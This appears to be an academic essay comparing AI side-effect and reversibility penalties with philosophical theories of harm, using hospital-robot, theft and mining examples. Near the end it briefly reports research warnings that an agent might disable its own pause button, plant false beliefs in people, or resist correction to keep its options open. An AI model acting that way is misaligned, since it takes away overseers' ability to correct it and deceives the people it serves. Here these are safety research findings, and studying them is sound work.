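Suppose an agent can use up an irreplaceable resource that would stay intact if the agent did nothing. If the state records only whether the resource is intact, using it up makes one of the two reachable states unreachable, and the penalty is 1/2. The penalty applies even though no one counts as a victim under the counterfactual comparative account, because it measures lost options regardless of whose they were.

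This result depends on leaving people out of the state. Suppose the state also includes which of two populations is alive two centuries later, and the agent can't exchange one for the other. There are now four states. If the agent does nothing, the first population will be alive and the resource intact, and the agent will still be able to reach two states, one with the resource and one without. If it chooses depletion, the second population will be alive, so the agent will no longer be able to reach either of those states, and the penalty is 2/4. But a harmless policy that led to the second population being born and left the resource intact would also make both states unreachable, so its penalty would be 2/4 as well.

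Over a long enough period, almost anything an agent does will affect who is born. A penalty that tracked identities would therefore apply to nearly every action and could not single out depletion. Parfit says we can ignore effects on identity when we can't predict them, and a designer would probably have to do the same.

Even if the state representation omits people's identities, the penalty measures the wrong feature of depletion. Parfit says there would be no objection to using up a resource if we also invented technology that gave later people the same range of opportunities. Relative reachability would still give a penalty of 1/2 for the lost resource, because it doesn't offset lost options with new ones. The penalty would also be the same whether later people ended up slightly or drastically worse off.

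The penalty's success isn't pure luck, since people who lose a resource often do have worse lives, but this makes the penalty at best a warning sign. Q doesn't require a victim either, but it depends on how well people's lives go. It can therefore distinguish A from B, and it doesn't count against a loss that technology has made good. Boonin sees no objection to depletion if it makes nobody worse off, so on his view the penalty would signal a problem where there is none.

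Weighting each state, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, would bring the penalty closer to Q. Suppose the designer of the clinic's agent gives the state with no child a weight of 0, the state with A a weight of 0.4 and the state with B a weight of 0.7. Implanting A gives up the chance of B, so the penalty is 0.7/3, or about 0.23. Implanting B gives up the chance of A, so the penalty is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. The agent now has a reason to choose B, but only because the designer set the weights according to how well each child would live. It would still incur a penalty of 0.13 for creating a child with a good life, and none for implanting neither.

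## Is a harm that can be undone still a harm?

The agents in the clinic and in Depletion incurred penalties because nobody can reverse a birth or refill an exhausted mine. But a penalty on irreversibility gives little or no weight to losses that don't last, such as a bruise that fades, a prison term that ends, or stolen money that is returned. Most theories of harm count these losses.

### Three losses that don't last

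Suppose a hospital robot traps a patient's hand in a bed rail. She is in agony for ten minutes before the robot frees her hand, which is uninjured. The robot harmed her on the non-comparative account, because Harman's list includes pain and sets no minimum duration. It also harmed her on the counterfactual comparative account, because her life would have gone slightly better without those ten minutes. On the temporal account it harmed her because she was worse off during the ten minutes than before them, and her recovery doesn't change that.

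Both comparisons have to cover the whole period. If they covered only her condition an hour later, neither would show any harm, and by the same reasoning torture that left no trace would be harmless.

A short wrongful detention is a harder case. A security robot mistakes a visitor for an intruder and locks her in an office for an hour. If she spends the hour frightened, all three theories count it as harm, for the same reasons as the pain. If she calmly reads the book she would have read at home, nothing on Harman's list has happened to her, but Shiffrin could still count the detention as harm because it clashes with her will. On the temporal and counterfactual accounts, the answer depends on whether freedom of movement is itself part of how well her life goes. Perry would probably count it among her interests, since he thought the detained model lost something when she lost the option of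 entering the pageant. None of these verdicts depends on whether the robot later releases her.

The third case comes from Richens and colleagues. Bob has $1. Alice hacks into his credit card and steals, say, $50, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $50. On the temporal account, Bob suffered harm from the theft until the gift. On Harman's list, he suffered harm only if being short of money left him hungry or distressed. On the counterfactual comparative account, the theft did him almost no overall harm, because without it Eve would have given him nothing and he would still have ended up with $1.

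Richens and colleagues think Alice's theft was harmful whether or not someone reimbursed Bob. They argue that one person's good deed should not, by default, cancel the harm another person did, partly because we may want to punish Alice and reward Eve in proportion to what each did. Their path-specific formula gives this result by removing the theft while holding Eve's gift fixed. Bob would then have $51, so the direct harm is 50, although the total harm is zero.

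The case is meant as an objection to the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, which relies on a default level of well-being. If Bob's default is the $1 he started with, he isn't below it, so by this definition Alice did him no harm. The numerical version gives a harm of 50 only if the default is at least $51, an amount Bob never had. A larger theft would need a higher default.

A defender of the definition could reply that this model leaves out time. If the outcome includes Bob's balance on each day, then a day in debt followed by repayment is worse than no debt at all. If the default is that Bob is never in debt, the theft harms him, but the harm is measured by how bad one day in debt is for him, not by the $50.

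The smaller figure seems closer to what Bob suffered. Alice's punishment doesn't have to depend on that figure, since courts also punish attempted thefts in which the victim loses nothing. Eve's $50 gift moved most of the loss from Bob to herself.

### Restoration and compensation

Restoring someone means returning them to the condition they lost, as Eve did for Bob when she brought his balance back to $1. Compensating someone means giving them something else of value. Nobody can give the visitor her hour back, but the building's owner can pay her $200. Neither restoration nor compensation is the same as never having harmed the person, because both come after the loss.

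Money makes restoration look easier than it usually is, because any dollar can replace another. If Alice had stolen Bob's wedding ring and Eve had bought him an identical one, Bob might regard the new ring as compensation rather than restoration.

One simple argument that compensation doesn't erase a harm is that the owner pays the visitor because the robot harmed her. If the payment meant that she had never been harmed, there would be no reason to make it. A supporter of the counterfactual comparative account can accept this by assessing the detention separately from the whole course of events. The detention was bad for her, but the detention and the payment together left her better off if she values $200 more than a free hour.

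The account cannot separate the detention from the payment if the owner pays automatically. Without the detention, the visitor would not have received the $200, so the account implies that the detention itself benefited her overall. On this account, a rich enough owner could lock people up without harming them overall. The account still allows that the detention harmed her in one respect. Shiffrin's example of breaking the sleeping woman's arm has the same structure.

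The law uses a counterfactual comparison to set compensation. *Compensating for the loss of a chance* (2014) compares several legal rules for this. Under one rule, the victim's position after compensation must have the same expected value as her position without the wrong. A payment that overcompensates her in some outcomes must then undercompensate her in others, so a particular victim can receive too little even when the payment satisfies the rule.

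### What the penalties do with a passing loss

The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero for trapping the patient's hand, locking the office door, or locking up the model, as long as the agent could still restore everything, even if it never does.

In the repaid theft, suppose the state records only whether Bob has his money, and an agent in Alice's place has already spent it. If Eve is certain to repay Bob, the agent can reach the state in which he has his money by waiting, so the undiscounted penalty for the theft is zero even though the agent repays nothing. If the state also recorded Eve's balance, the agent would have lost access to the state in which Bob and Eve both have all their money. The penalty would then be positive, but it would not show which of them had borne the loss.

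All three theories count the patient's agony as harm, so none of them supports the penalty in this case. In the cases of the heart attack and the birth of the 14-year-old girl's child, a defender of the penalty could side with at least one theory.

Other measures of reversibility have the same gap. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes an agent that learns a quantity which tends to rise when a change is hard to reverse, and uses it as a penalty. Reversible changes incur no penalty on average. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), the agent records its state before each action and checks whether that state returns within K steps. It scores the action 1 if so and 0 if not, and keeps a running average. If K is 20, an action that causes ten steps of agony scores the same as wheeling a trolley down a corridor and back, as long as the earlier state returns in time.

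Discounting makes the penalty depend on how long recovery takes. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Krakovna and colleagues used in their experiments, a state that takes ten steps to regain counts as about 0.10 lost. The figure is the same whether the patient is in agony for those ten steps or the robot is waiting for a lift.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. Their measure includes the time it takes to reach a state but not the reward the agent would lose on the way, so a state one step away counts as close even if that step brings a large negative reward. They suggest adding a term for this lost reward. The term would help the patient only if the designer had already attached a negative reward to her pain.

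The formula also counts the time the agent would need to put things right, when it should count how long the person suffers. Suppose the security robot can unlock the office in one step. The state in which the visitor is free then counts as 0.01 lost, before the formula averages over all states. With the stepwise inaction baseline and inaction rollouts, the robot incurs this penalty once, when it locks the door. After that, she would stay locked in even if the robot did nothing, so the penalty is the same whether it holds her for a minute or a month.

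The plain inaction baseline does better, because the robot receives the 0.01 penalty at every step while she is inside. But she would have to stay there for 100 steps before the total equalled the penalty for a single step with one state permanently unreachable.

### Is anything completely reversible?

A defender of these measures can reply that the examples leave too much out of their descriptions of the world. The patient remembers the pain, and the visitor is an hour older. If the state includes memories and elapsed time, the agent can never restore it exactly, and even the undiscounted penalty is positive.

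Elapsed time doesn't affect how the penalty ranks actions. With the starting-state baseline, the agent can't return to the earlier time whatever it does, so elapsed time adds the same amount to the penalty for every action, including doing nothing. With either inaction baseline, the penalty compares two states at the same moment, so elapsed time adds nothing.

Memories do affect the penalty, but good and bad memories affect it equally. Suppose the state contains many independent yes-or-no facts, one for each lasting memory that somebody might form. As with the breakable vases, the first memory the agent causes adds 0.5 to the penalty, whether the patient remembers agony or a good joke.

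The penalty also approaches its maximum of 1 quickly. If ten people remember seeing the robot go by, the total is already 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.999. A permanent injury, recorded as one more yes-or-no fact, would then add only about 0.0005. An agent with this penalty would have a strong reason to avoid being seen, but once ten people had seen it, it would have almost no reason to avoid hurting them.

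An irreversibility penalty that includes memories still misses pain that nobody remembers. Some sedatives stop patients from forming memories, so a patient could suffer during a procedure and recall nothing afterwards. Her suffering would count as harm under all three theories.

The designer could avoid these problems by deciding which differences matter, as researchers who study software agents already do. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own tools and settings. It counts a recovery as successful if the restored system matches the old one in everything that matters for its operation, ignoring differences in timestamps and temporary identifiers.

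Sah and colleagues call recoverability "relational" because it depends partly on what information the agent saved and which repair operations it can use. They found 197 changes that improved an agent's abilities but failed the recovery test. An automatic solver could reverse 48 of these with the original set of repair operations and 191 with a larger set, though the changes themselves were the same. If reversibility decided whether something was a harm, adding a repair tool could turn a harm into a non-harm without altering what anyone had gone through.

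Their test also examines only the final state, so it doesn't separately limit side effects of the recovery that disappear before the check. This simplification is reasonable for a configuration file, but the test could miss a patient's pain if it ended before the check.

### Reversibility labels for AI agents

Language-model agents now send messages, edit files and make bookings by calling software tools, and several research groups have proposed labelling those calls by how reversible they are. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions into reversible ones, ones that a further action can make up for (such as sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification), and irreversible ones. Its interface shows the user which effects an undo button won't reverse, to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

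The most detailed test is in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which defines five classes and applies them to 536 tools on 20 servers. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them.

| Class | What it requires | Tools | Labels the review matched |
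|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| Restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 11 of 33 |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | 115 | 30 of 34 |

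The review matched 75 of the draft's 148 labels. Of the other 73 ratings, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class and six in a more reversible one. Agreement was lowest in the draft's restorable class, where the review moved 15 of the 31 tools to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and five to irreversible.

These figures suggest that exact restoration is rarer than it looks, but they don't measure accuracy, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: the agent must have a full record of the earlier state, it must be able to write that state back without help, and no one outside can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the third condition, because people may already have read it.

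In the recovery tests, an agent edited a text file and then tried to undo the edit. The 48 trials combined four versions of the file, four situations and three recovery methods. When a colleague had changed a different paragraph in the meantime, restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work in all four versions. A more cautious method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. A third method merged the versions, removing the mistake and keeping the colleague's paragraph. When both edits affected the same line, the merging method also left the file unchanged.

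A database test had a similar result. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but it also destroyed the new row.

On the starting-state baseline, both restorations would count as complete successes. But the colleague had a finished paragraph before the restoration and would have kept it if the agent had left the file alone. If losing the work made her worse off, the temporal and counterfactual accounts both imply that undoing the mistake harmed her. An agent can therefore cause harm by successfully restoring an earlier state, much as the agent in the sushi restaurant caused harm by keeping the dish whole.

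Waghmare and Sufi say that a compensable action can still do serious harm, take up time or affect people before the compensation arrives, and that their classes shouldn't replace an assessment of severity. The classes may still be useful for deciding when to ask a person for approval. In recordings of earlier agent runs, a gate built on them would have paused before all 29 actions that the researchers could link to a successful attack. A simpler rule that distinguished reading from writing would have paused before 18. The gate would have paused before the other 11 only because it treated web retrieval as a way for information to leak out.

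Other schemes have less to do with harm because they serve a different purpose. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes to study what happens when a user changes her mind while an agent is working. Its algorithm undoes or compensates for steps only from the first one that conflicts with the new request. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the algorithm matched the quality of starting over while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps.

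In this scheme, compensation succeeds if the result is acceptable under the user's new instructions. Suppose an agent emails a whole office that a colleague has committed fraud, and then sends a correction. The user may be satisfied, but the colleague has spent an afternoon under suspicion. Zhai and colleagues also leave elapsed time out of the state, because nobody can recover it and it doesn't affect what to roll back. But for the visitor in the locked office, the lost hour is most of the harm.

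*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces classes with a score from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse scores close to 1, one that can only be compensated for loses a fraction for costs such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible one scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. Like the unreachability penalty, the score is insensitive to magnitude. If a cancellation fee takes a tenth off the score of each of ten bookings, all ten together score 0.9, the same as one booking, although cancelling them would cost ten times as much.

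Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The gate raised the average task reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company, and often lowered it for the stronger models. Kang and colleagues say that the score measures how recoverable an action is rather than how safe it is overall, and that reward does not directly measure prevented harm.

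### Irreversibility as a measure of severity

A more plausible view is that irreversibility makes a harm worse. Khan and Prithula (2026) take this view in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, which catalogues more than 66 types of harm. They define harm as an adverse effect or damage, without requiring it to be permanent, and treat irreversibility and duration as features that increase its severity. An irreversible harm is worse because it rules out repair or compensation, and a longer-lasting harm is worse because its effects accumulate. They rank environmental damage as the hardest kind of harm to reverse and loss of money or work as the easiest.

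They also compare how much weight 11 ethical theories give to reversibility. Utilitarians give it a lot of weight, because a lasting harm produces more suffering. Theories based on duties or rights give it little, because breaking a promise or violating a right is still wrong even if someone later repairs the damage. These are the researchers' own summaries of broad traditions, but the contrast fits the repaid theft, where Eve's gift reduced what Bob suffered without making Alice's theft any less wrong.

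Irreversibility and duration overlap, so counting both in full could count the same thing twice. On Unruh's illustrative method, a loss that lasts the remaining 40 years of someone's life is already four times as severe as an otherwise equal loss that lasts ten years. But a reversible harm can last longer than an irreversible one. A woman whose curable migraine goes untreated for a year suffers far more harm than a man who gets an equally intense but incurable headache an hour before he dies. Irreversibility may still matter separately when it takes away someone's hope of recovery or makes a mistake impossible to correct.

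Duration could sometimes decide whether something is a harm. If harms have to be of a minimum size, as Hanna allowed, a mild discomfort might count as one only if it lasts long enough. But ten minutes of agony would exceed any reasonable minimum, even with no lasting effects.

If this view is right, a measure of harm should include irreversibility as a multiplier. A designer would first work out how badly an effect sets someone back, then increase that figure if the effect couldn't be undone. The patient's agony would get a positive score, and breaking a vase that nobody wanted would score zero, however permanent the damage. Relative reachability instead uses the loss of options as the whole score.

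## Why penalise an irreversible change that harms no one?

Suppose a hospital robot gives a woman an injection that permanently cures her chronic illness, then rolls over a pebble and crushes it to dust. Apart from the prick of the needle, none of the three theories counts either event as a harm. The woman is better off than before and better off than she would have been without the injection, and the pebble has no well-being to lose. But the robot can't undo either change, so a penalty on irreversibility applies to both.

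### Cures, lessons and pebbles

The penalties are easy to work out if the state records only one fact, such as whether the woman is ill or well. Before the injection the robot could reach both states, and afterwards it can reach only the one in which she is well. If she would otherwise have stayed ill, then without discounting, the unreachability penalty is 1 and the relative reachability penalty is 1/2. The figures are the same for the pebble, and for teaching a girl to read if she will never forget how. The robot incurs the penalty because it can no longer return to a world in which the woman is ill or the girl can't read.

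Relative reachability penalises vaccinating a boy more than grinding a pebble. Suppose he can be unvaccinated and healthy, unvaccinated and ill, or vaccinated and healthy. At first the robot can bring about all three states, because it could expose him to the disease. After the vaccination it can reach only the third, so the penalty is 2/3, half of which comes from the robot no longer being able to make him ill.

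Attainable utility gives a similar result. Suppose one auxiliary reward function gives a point for every step in which the girl can't read, and another gives a point for every step in which she can. With a discount factor of 0.99, her last lesson lowers the attainable value of the first from 100 to 0 and raises that of the second from 99 to 100. The average absolute change is 50.5, almost all of which comes from losing the ability to keep her illiterate.

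The gain is small in that example because the robot could have taught her one step later anyway, but it is larger when an opportunity is about to expire. Suppose enrolment at the girl's school closes tonight, and enrolling her doesn't commit her to attending. If the robot enrols her, she may or may not learn to read, but if it does nothing, she never will. The relative reachability penalty for enrolling her is zero if it counts only decreases in reachability, but 1/2, the same as for the pebble, if it counts all changes. Penalising all changes therefore discourages the robot from enrolling her, just as it discourages a robot from disabling its off-switch.

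A designer can reply that if the robot's job is to cure or teach people, the task reward will outweigh the penalty, as it does when a cook breaks eggs. But this reply doesn't cover benefits that nobody thought to include in the task.

### Whose options?

The standard penalties measure what the agent itself can still do. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) criticises relative reachability, attainable utility and the future-tasks reward for this. In one example, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has finished using it. The agent could return the tool at any moment, so its own options are intact, but nobody else can get any work done.

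People can also lose control of their surroundings gradually. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. If the assistant can cancel any booking, the undiscounted reachability penalty is zero, no matter how hard it becomes for the manager's colleagues to meet.

Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's control with a form of empowerment, the measure that Amodei and colleagues considered applying to the agent itself. A bystander who chooses equally often among four moves has two bits of control if the moves lead to four different places, and none if the assistant's behaviour makes them all end in the same place. An assistant disempowers her if she has less control over time than she would have had alongside a reference assistant, which acted at random in the experiments.

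Yang and colleagues generated 400 small gridworlds, each containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes, and trained the assistant to help only the user. In one set of 100 layouts, the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of these layouts when its objective was to infer and serve the user's goal, but in only 27% when its objective was to increase the user's control. The researchers suggest that the goal-serving assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze her to get rid of it.

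Whether the assistant counts as disempowering the bystander also depends on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left her there because the user never needed that corner. This counts as disempowerment when the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, because that assistant would sometimes free her. It would not count under a no-op baseline, where the assistant does nothing.

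### Bringing other people into the calculation

The smallest fix is to weight the states, perhaps using human feedback, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested. If being ill has a weight of 0 and being well a weight of 1, there is no penalty for curing the woman and a penalty of 1/2 for making her incurably ill. Both states of the pebble can have a weight of 0. People couldn't weight every state individually, because each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Krakovna and colleagues separately suggested calculating reachability over a representative set of states, which would leave fewer to weight. Even with perfect weights, the formula measures what the agent can do.

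In the water-vat experiment by Tong and colleagues, the agent could fall into a vat and get stuck, so it learned that being in one was bad. With both the side-effect penalty and a reward for improving the other person's situation, it rescued him in 99.8% of episodes. In a version with nobody to rescue, an agent with that reward but no penalty left only 0.7% of the vats intact, compared with 99.2% for an agent with both. The penalty was therefore useful when combined with a reward that represented the person's interests. But an agent that learns what is bad from its own experience would probably miss harms it can't experience, such as hunger.

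Alamdari and colleagues use other people's prospects directly. When the agent finishes its task in state s, it receives an extra reward of

α · Σ P(V) · V(s)

Each value function V gives the total reward someone else can expect from that state onwards. P(V) is the probability that V is the right one, and the "caring coefficient" α sets how much the agent cares. Without discounting, the simplest future-tasks reward is the special case in which every value function belongs to the agent itself.

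A related version covers agents that act at the same time, and adds α times the second agent's reward to the first agent's. In one test, two agents each had to make a box in a factory with only one key. With α at zero, the first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it once α was above 1/90. Their combined score rose from −147 to −58. With α above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which moved 8 points from the first agent to the second and left the total unchanged.

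An agent rewarded for other people's prospects gains reward by curing the woman. Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that penalises only losses, which replaces V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and its value in the starting state. The cure then brings neither reward nor penalty. In one experiment, an agent could leave a doll anywhere for others to play with. With the plain version, it moved the doll closer to most of them. With the losses-only version, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one of them worse off.

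*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a robot chef in a student kitchen, which should leave some milk for others and keep allergens away from students who react to them. The robot would need realistic value functions for all the students, and the 2021 paper doesn't attempt to explain how to get them. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales, and the caring coefficients determine how conflicts between people are resolved. In a test with α set to 10 for a gardener called Alice, the agent spent 50 points on a fence to protect her flowers, and the fence forced Bob to take a longer route.

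Other researchers try to protect people's options without knowing what those people want. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the user's and the bystander's control equally. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant trained to increase only the user's control had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's control in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

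Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making human power the agent's whole objective. They define a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals g she might have, and V(g) is the probability that she would achieve g if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and other people's behaviour. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives someone one bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives none. When the robot adds up power across people, it gives extra weight to those with little, enough that taking away someone's last bit outweighs any gain to another person who already has at least one.

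This measure still gives the robot a reason to hesitate before an irreversible cure, because the patient loses a choice. If her only choice is whether to stay ill or ask for the cure, she has one bit of power before she is cured and none afterwards. Heitzig and Potham show that the robot would ask for confirmation before obeying an irreversible command. In a minimal model where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks twice. It eventually obeys, because if it always refused, she would never have had the choice.

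In their gridworld experiment, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way, without knowing where she wanted to go. They also warn that the robot might have an incentive to disable its own pause button if it considered its help valuable enough, or to give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people achieve more goals.

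*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) scores an action by what happens to its recipient. In its test world, people become thirsty and need water within two steps, and the water may be poisoned. Poisoning someone scores 0, failing to bring water in time scores 0.2, and everything else scores 1. The agent also considers the worst that could follow from each action, and it may not choose an action scoring below 0.5 if a better one is available. When the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the agent has to replace the water, because doing its own work first would leave too little time to help safely. The trained agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. The scores don't depend on whether a change is permanent, so a permanent change such as a cure would be allowed.

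The remedies differ in what the designer has to know about people, and in how they treat the permanent cure:

| Remedy | Knowledge of people it needs | Permanent cure |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted states | How much people value each state | No penalty if illness has no weight |
| Tong and colleagues | Whether their situation would also be bad for the agent | Rewarded only if the agent can learn what illness is like |
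| Alamdari and colleagues | What they want, how they will act and how to compare their rewards | Rewarded, or ignored in the losses-only version |
| Yang and colleagues | What actions they can take and what follows from them | Rewarded if illness limits what their actions can achieve |
| Heitzig and Potham | Their beliefs, habits and error rates, but not their actual goals | Given after the robot has checked |
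| Balogh | A list of harms, a way to observe their condition and a model of what happens next | Allowed |

### The value of keeping options open

The best defence of the original penalties is that designers don't know everything that matters to people, and an agent that avoids irreversible changes leaves time to find out. This defence doesn't depend on measuring harm. A robot that shreds a box of old letters might destroy something of value, though one that grinds up a pebble probably doesn't.

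Economists worked out this argument in the case of wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher presented it in 1974, and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) helped to develop it. The OECD describes the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only when the commitment can't be undone, its effects are uncertain and waiting may reveal more about them.

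Suppose a community can build a mine in a valley now or wait one period. The mine is permanent and yields 60 in each period. The untouched valley yields 50 in the first period and either 100 or nothing in the second, with equal probability, so its expected yield in the second period is also 50. The community will know by the second period which it will be.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Expected total |
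|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Never build | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Wait, then build without learning anything | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Wait, learn the valley's value, then choose | 50 | 80 | 130 |

Waiting is the best plan because the community can learn what the valley is worth before it decides. It can then keep the valley if the valley is worth 100 and build the mine if the valley is worth nothing, which raises the expected value of the second period to (100 + 60)/2 = 80. A community that ignored this chance to learn would build now, because the mine has the higher expected value in both periods.

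The quasi-option value is the 20 points that learning adds to the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher treated it as a reduction in the net benefits of development, so it plays the same role as a side-effect penalty. An agent that didn't foresee the chance to learn would value building the mine at 120 and waiting at 110, so it would build. A penalty of 20 would reduce the value of building to 100, and the agent would wait.

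*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* describes the same situation for firms, which usually can't recover what they invest but can often postpone investing until they know more.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, apply similar reasoning to an agent whose designer will reveal the true objective later. If the chance of this happening is p at each step, the agent's best policy until then is to maximise

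(1 − p) · R(s) + p · V(s)

Here R(s) is the average reward for state s over all the objectives the designer might have, and V(s) is the average of what the agent could achieve from s under each of them. Future steps are discounted by a factor of (1 − p)γ. If p is zero, the second term disappears, because no correction will come and the agent has no reason to keep options open for one.

The researchers tested the attainable utility penalty by correcting agents after ten steps and scoring them under 1,000 random objectives. On a board with a crate that could get stuck in a corner, the penalised agent did better than an unpenalised one under 780 of the objectives. On a board with a person it could bump into, it did better under only 493. The researchers were unsure why the results differed between the boards. The penalised agent did far better under the designers' intended objective, which counted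 the collision as bad. Avoiding the person therefore greatly improved the score under that objective but made little difference under the average random one.

Turner and colleagues didn't derive any existing penalty from their theory, and they say that choosing a baseline is still "more of an art than a science". They also warn that an agent trying to keep its own options open might prevent people from correcting it. In the valley, the same community learns and chooses, whereas an agent's options have this kind of value for people only if the agent will use them as people ask.

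### When waiting is the mistake

Waiting can be irreversible too. If the mining permit expires after the first period, waiting is worth only 100, and the community should build now. For a patient with a growing tumour, each day's delay may rule out a treatment. The OECD points out that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible, and gives the example of money spent on fishing boats that have no other use. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly notes that precautions against environmental damage can have irreversible costs of their own.

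Penalties with an inaction baseline can't take this into account, because they never penalise an agent that does nothing. The starting-state baseline counts what is lost in the meantime, but it also leads the agent to interfere, as with the diner's sushi.

Even when delay closes no options, it may sacrifice too much. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility and the prospect of learning favour caution more widely than economists had generally recognised. But this effect fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are unwilling to accept much less now in return for more later.

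Options also differ in value. Suppose the pebble has a one-in-a-million chance of being a fossil worth 100, and grinding it up is worth 1. The quasi-option value of leaving it alone is then about 0.0001. The quasi-option value of delaying the cure is zero if the woman is certain to prefer being well, because nothing anyone could learn would change the decision. Delay would also prolong her illness. Relative reachability still gives both changes a penalty of 1/2.

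Sunstein also gives a reason, distinct from option value, to care about irreversible losses. Some things, such as a species, have a value that money and other goods can't replace. This could justify a penalty even if nobody expected to learn anything new. But it gives no reason to preserve an illness, and it applies to a vase only if the vase was special to somebody. Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, since an afternoon spent playing tennis never comes back.

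Option value also can't explain what is wrong with harms that leave every option open, such as the patient's ten minutes of agony with her hand trapped in the bed rail. Her pain was bad because of how it felt, and nobody needed further information to know that.

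## Can an objective measure harm directly?

A designer who wants a hospital robot to avoid hurting patients could put harm itself into the objective. Richens and colleagues do this with a harm-penalised utility:

V = U − λ · h

Here U is how good the outcome is for the person the agent serves, h is the harm, and λ is the agent's harm aversion. The counterfactual formula for h compares the outcome with what a default action would have led to. The full objective has the same form as one with a side-effect penalty, but U replaces the task reward and h replaces deviation from a baseline.

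### Benefit minus harm

An agent that simply maximises U already takes some account of harm. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any action a and default action ā,

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

where b is the benefit. In any one case the action turns out either better or worse than the default would have, so at least one of b and h is zero, and subtracting h from b gives the difference in utility. An ordinary utility maximiser therefore gives a unit of harm the same weight as a unit of benefit. A harm-penalised agent maximises benefit minus (1 + λ) times harm.

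Under each of the two treatments, 80% of patients survive, compared with 50% if untreated. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. A utility maximiser is indifferent between them, but an agent with any harm aversion prefers treatment 1.

The size of λ matters more when treatment 2 is the only drug available. Using it scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, and leaving patients untreated scores 0.5. If λ is above 3, the agent treats nobody, even though the drug would raise survival from 50 to 80 patients in every 100. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how many patients a drug must save for each one it kills.

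Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An agent that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An agent with a penalty on variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty. It would rather cancel the investment, because its penalty covers market swings it did not cause. A harm-averse agent, whose default is to leave the investment alone, makes the trade if λ is above about 12 and multiplies by 20 if λ is lower.

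### Objectives that score only outcomes

Most objectives in machine learning are what Richens and colleagues call factual. They have the form J(a, x, y), a score that depends only on the action a, the context x and the outcome y. Rewards, costs and human ratings can all take this form. The main theorem concerns every such objective. For any J, there is some change in the environment after which an action a that maximises E[J | a, x] is needlessly harmful, meaning that another action a′ satisfies

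E[U | a′, x] ≥ E[U | a, x] and E[h | a′, x] < E[h | a, x]

In words, the agent could have done at least as well for the person overall while harming her less. Retraining the agent in the new environment doesn't help if J stays the same.

The theorem covers a single decision by a single agent. It assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, and that the change in the environment affects only how outcomes depend on actions. The outcomes must also matter enough to the person that, for the default and at least two other actions, the best outcome of each is better for her than the worst outcome of any other. This condition fails for a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated.

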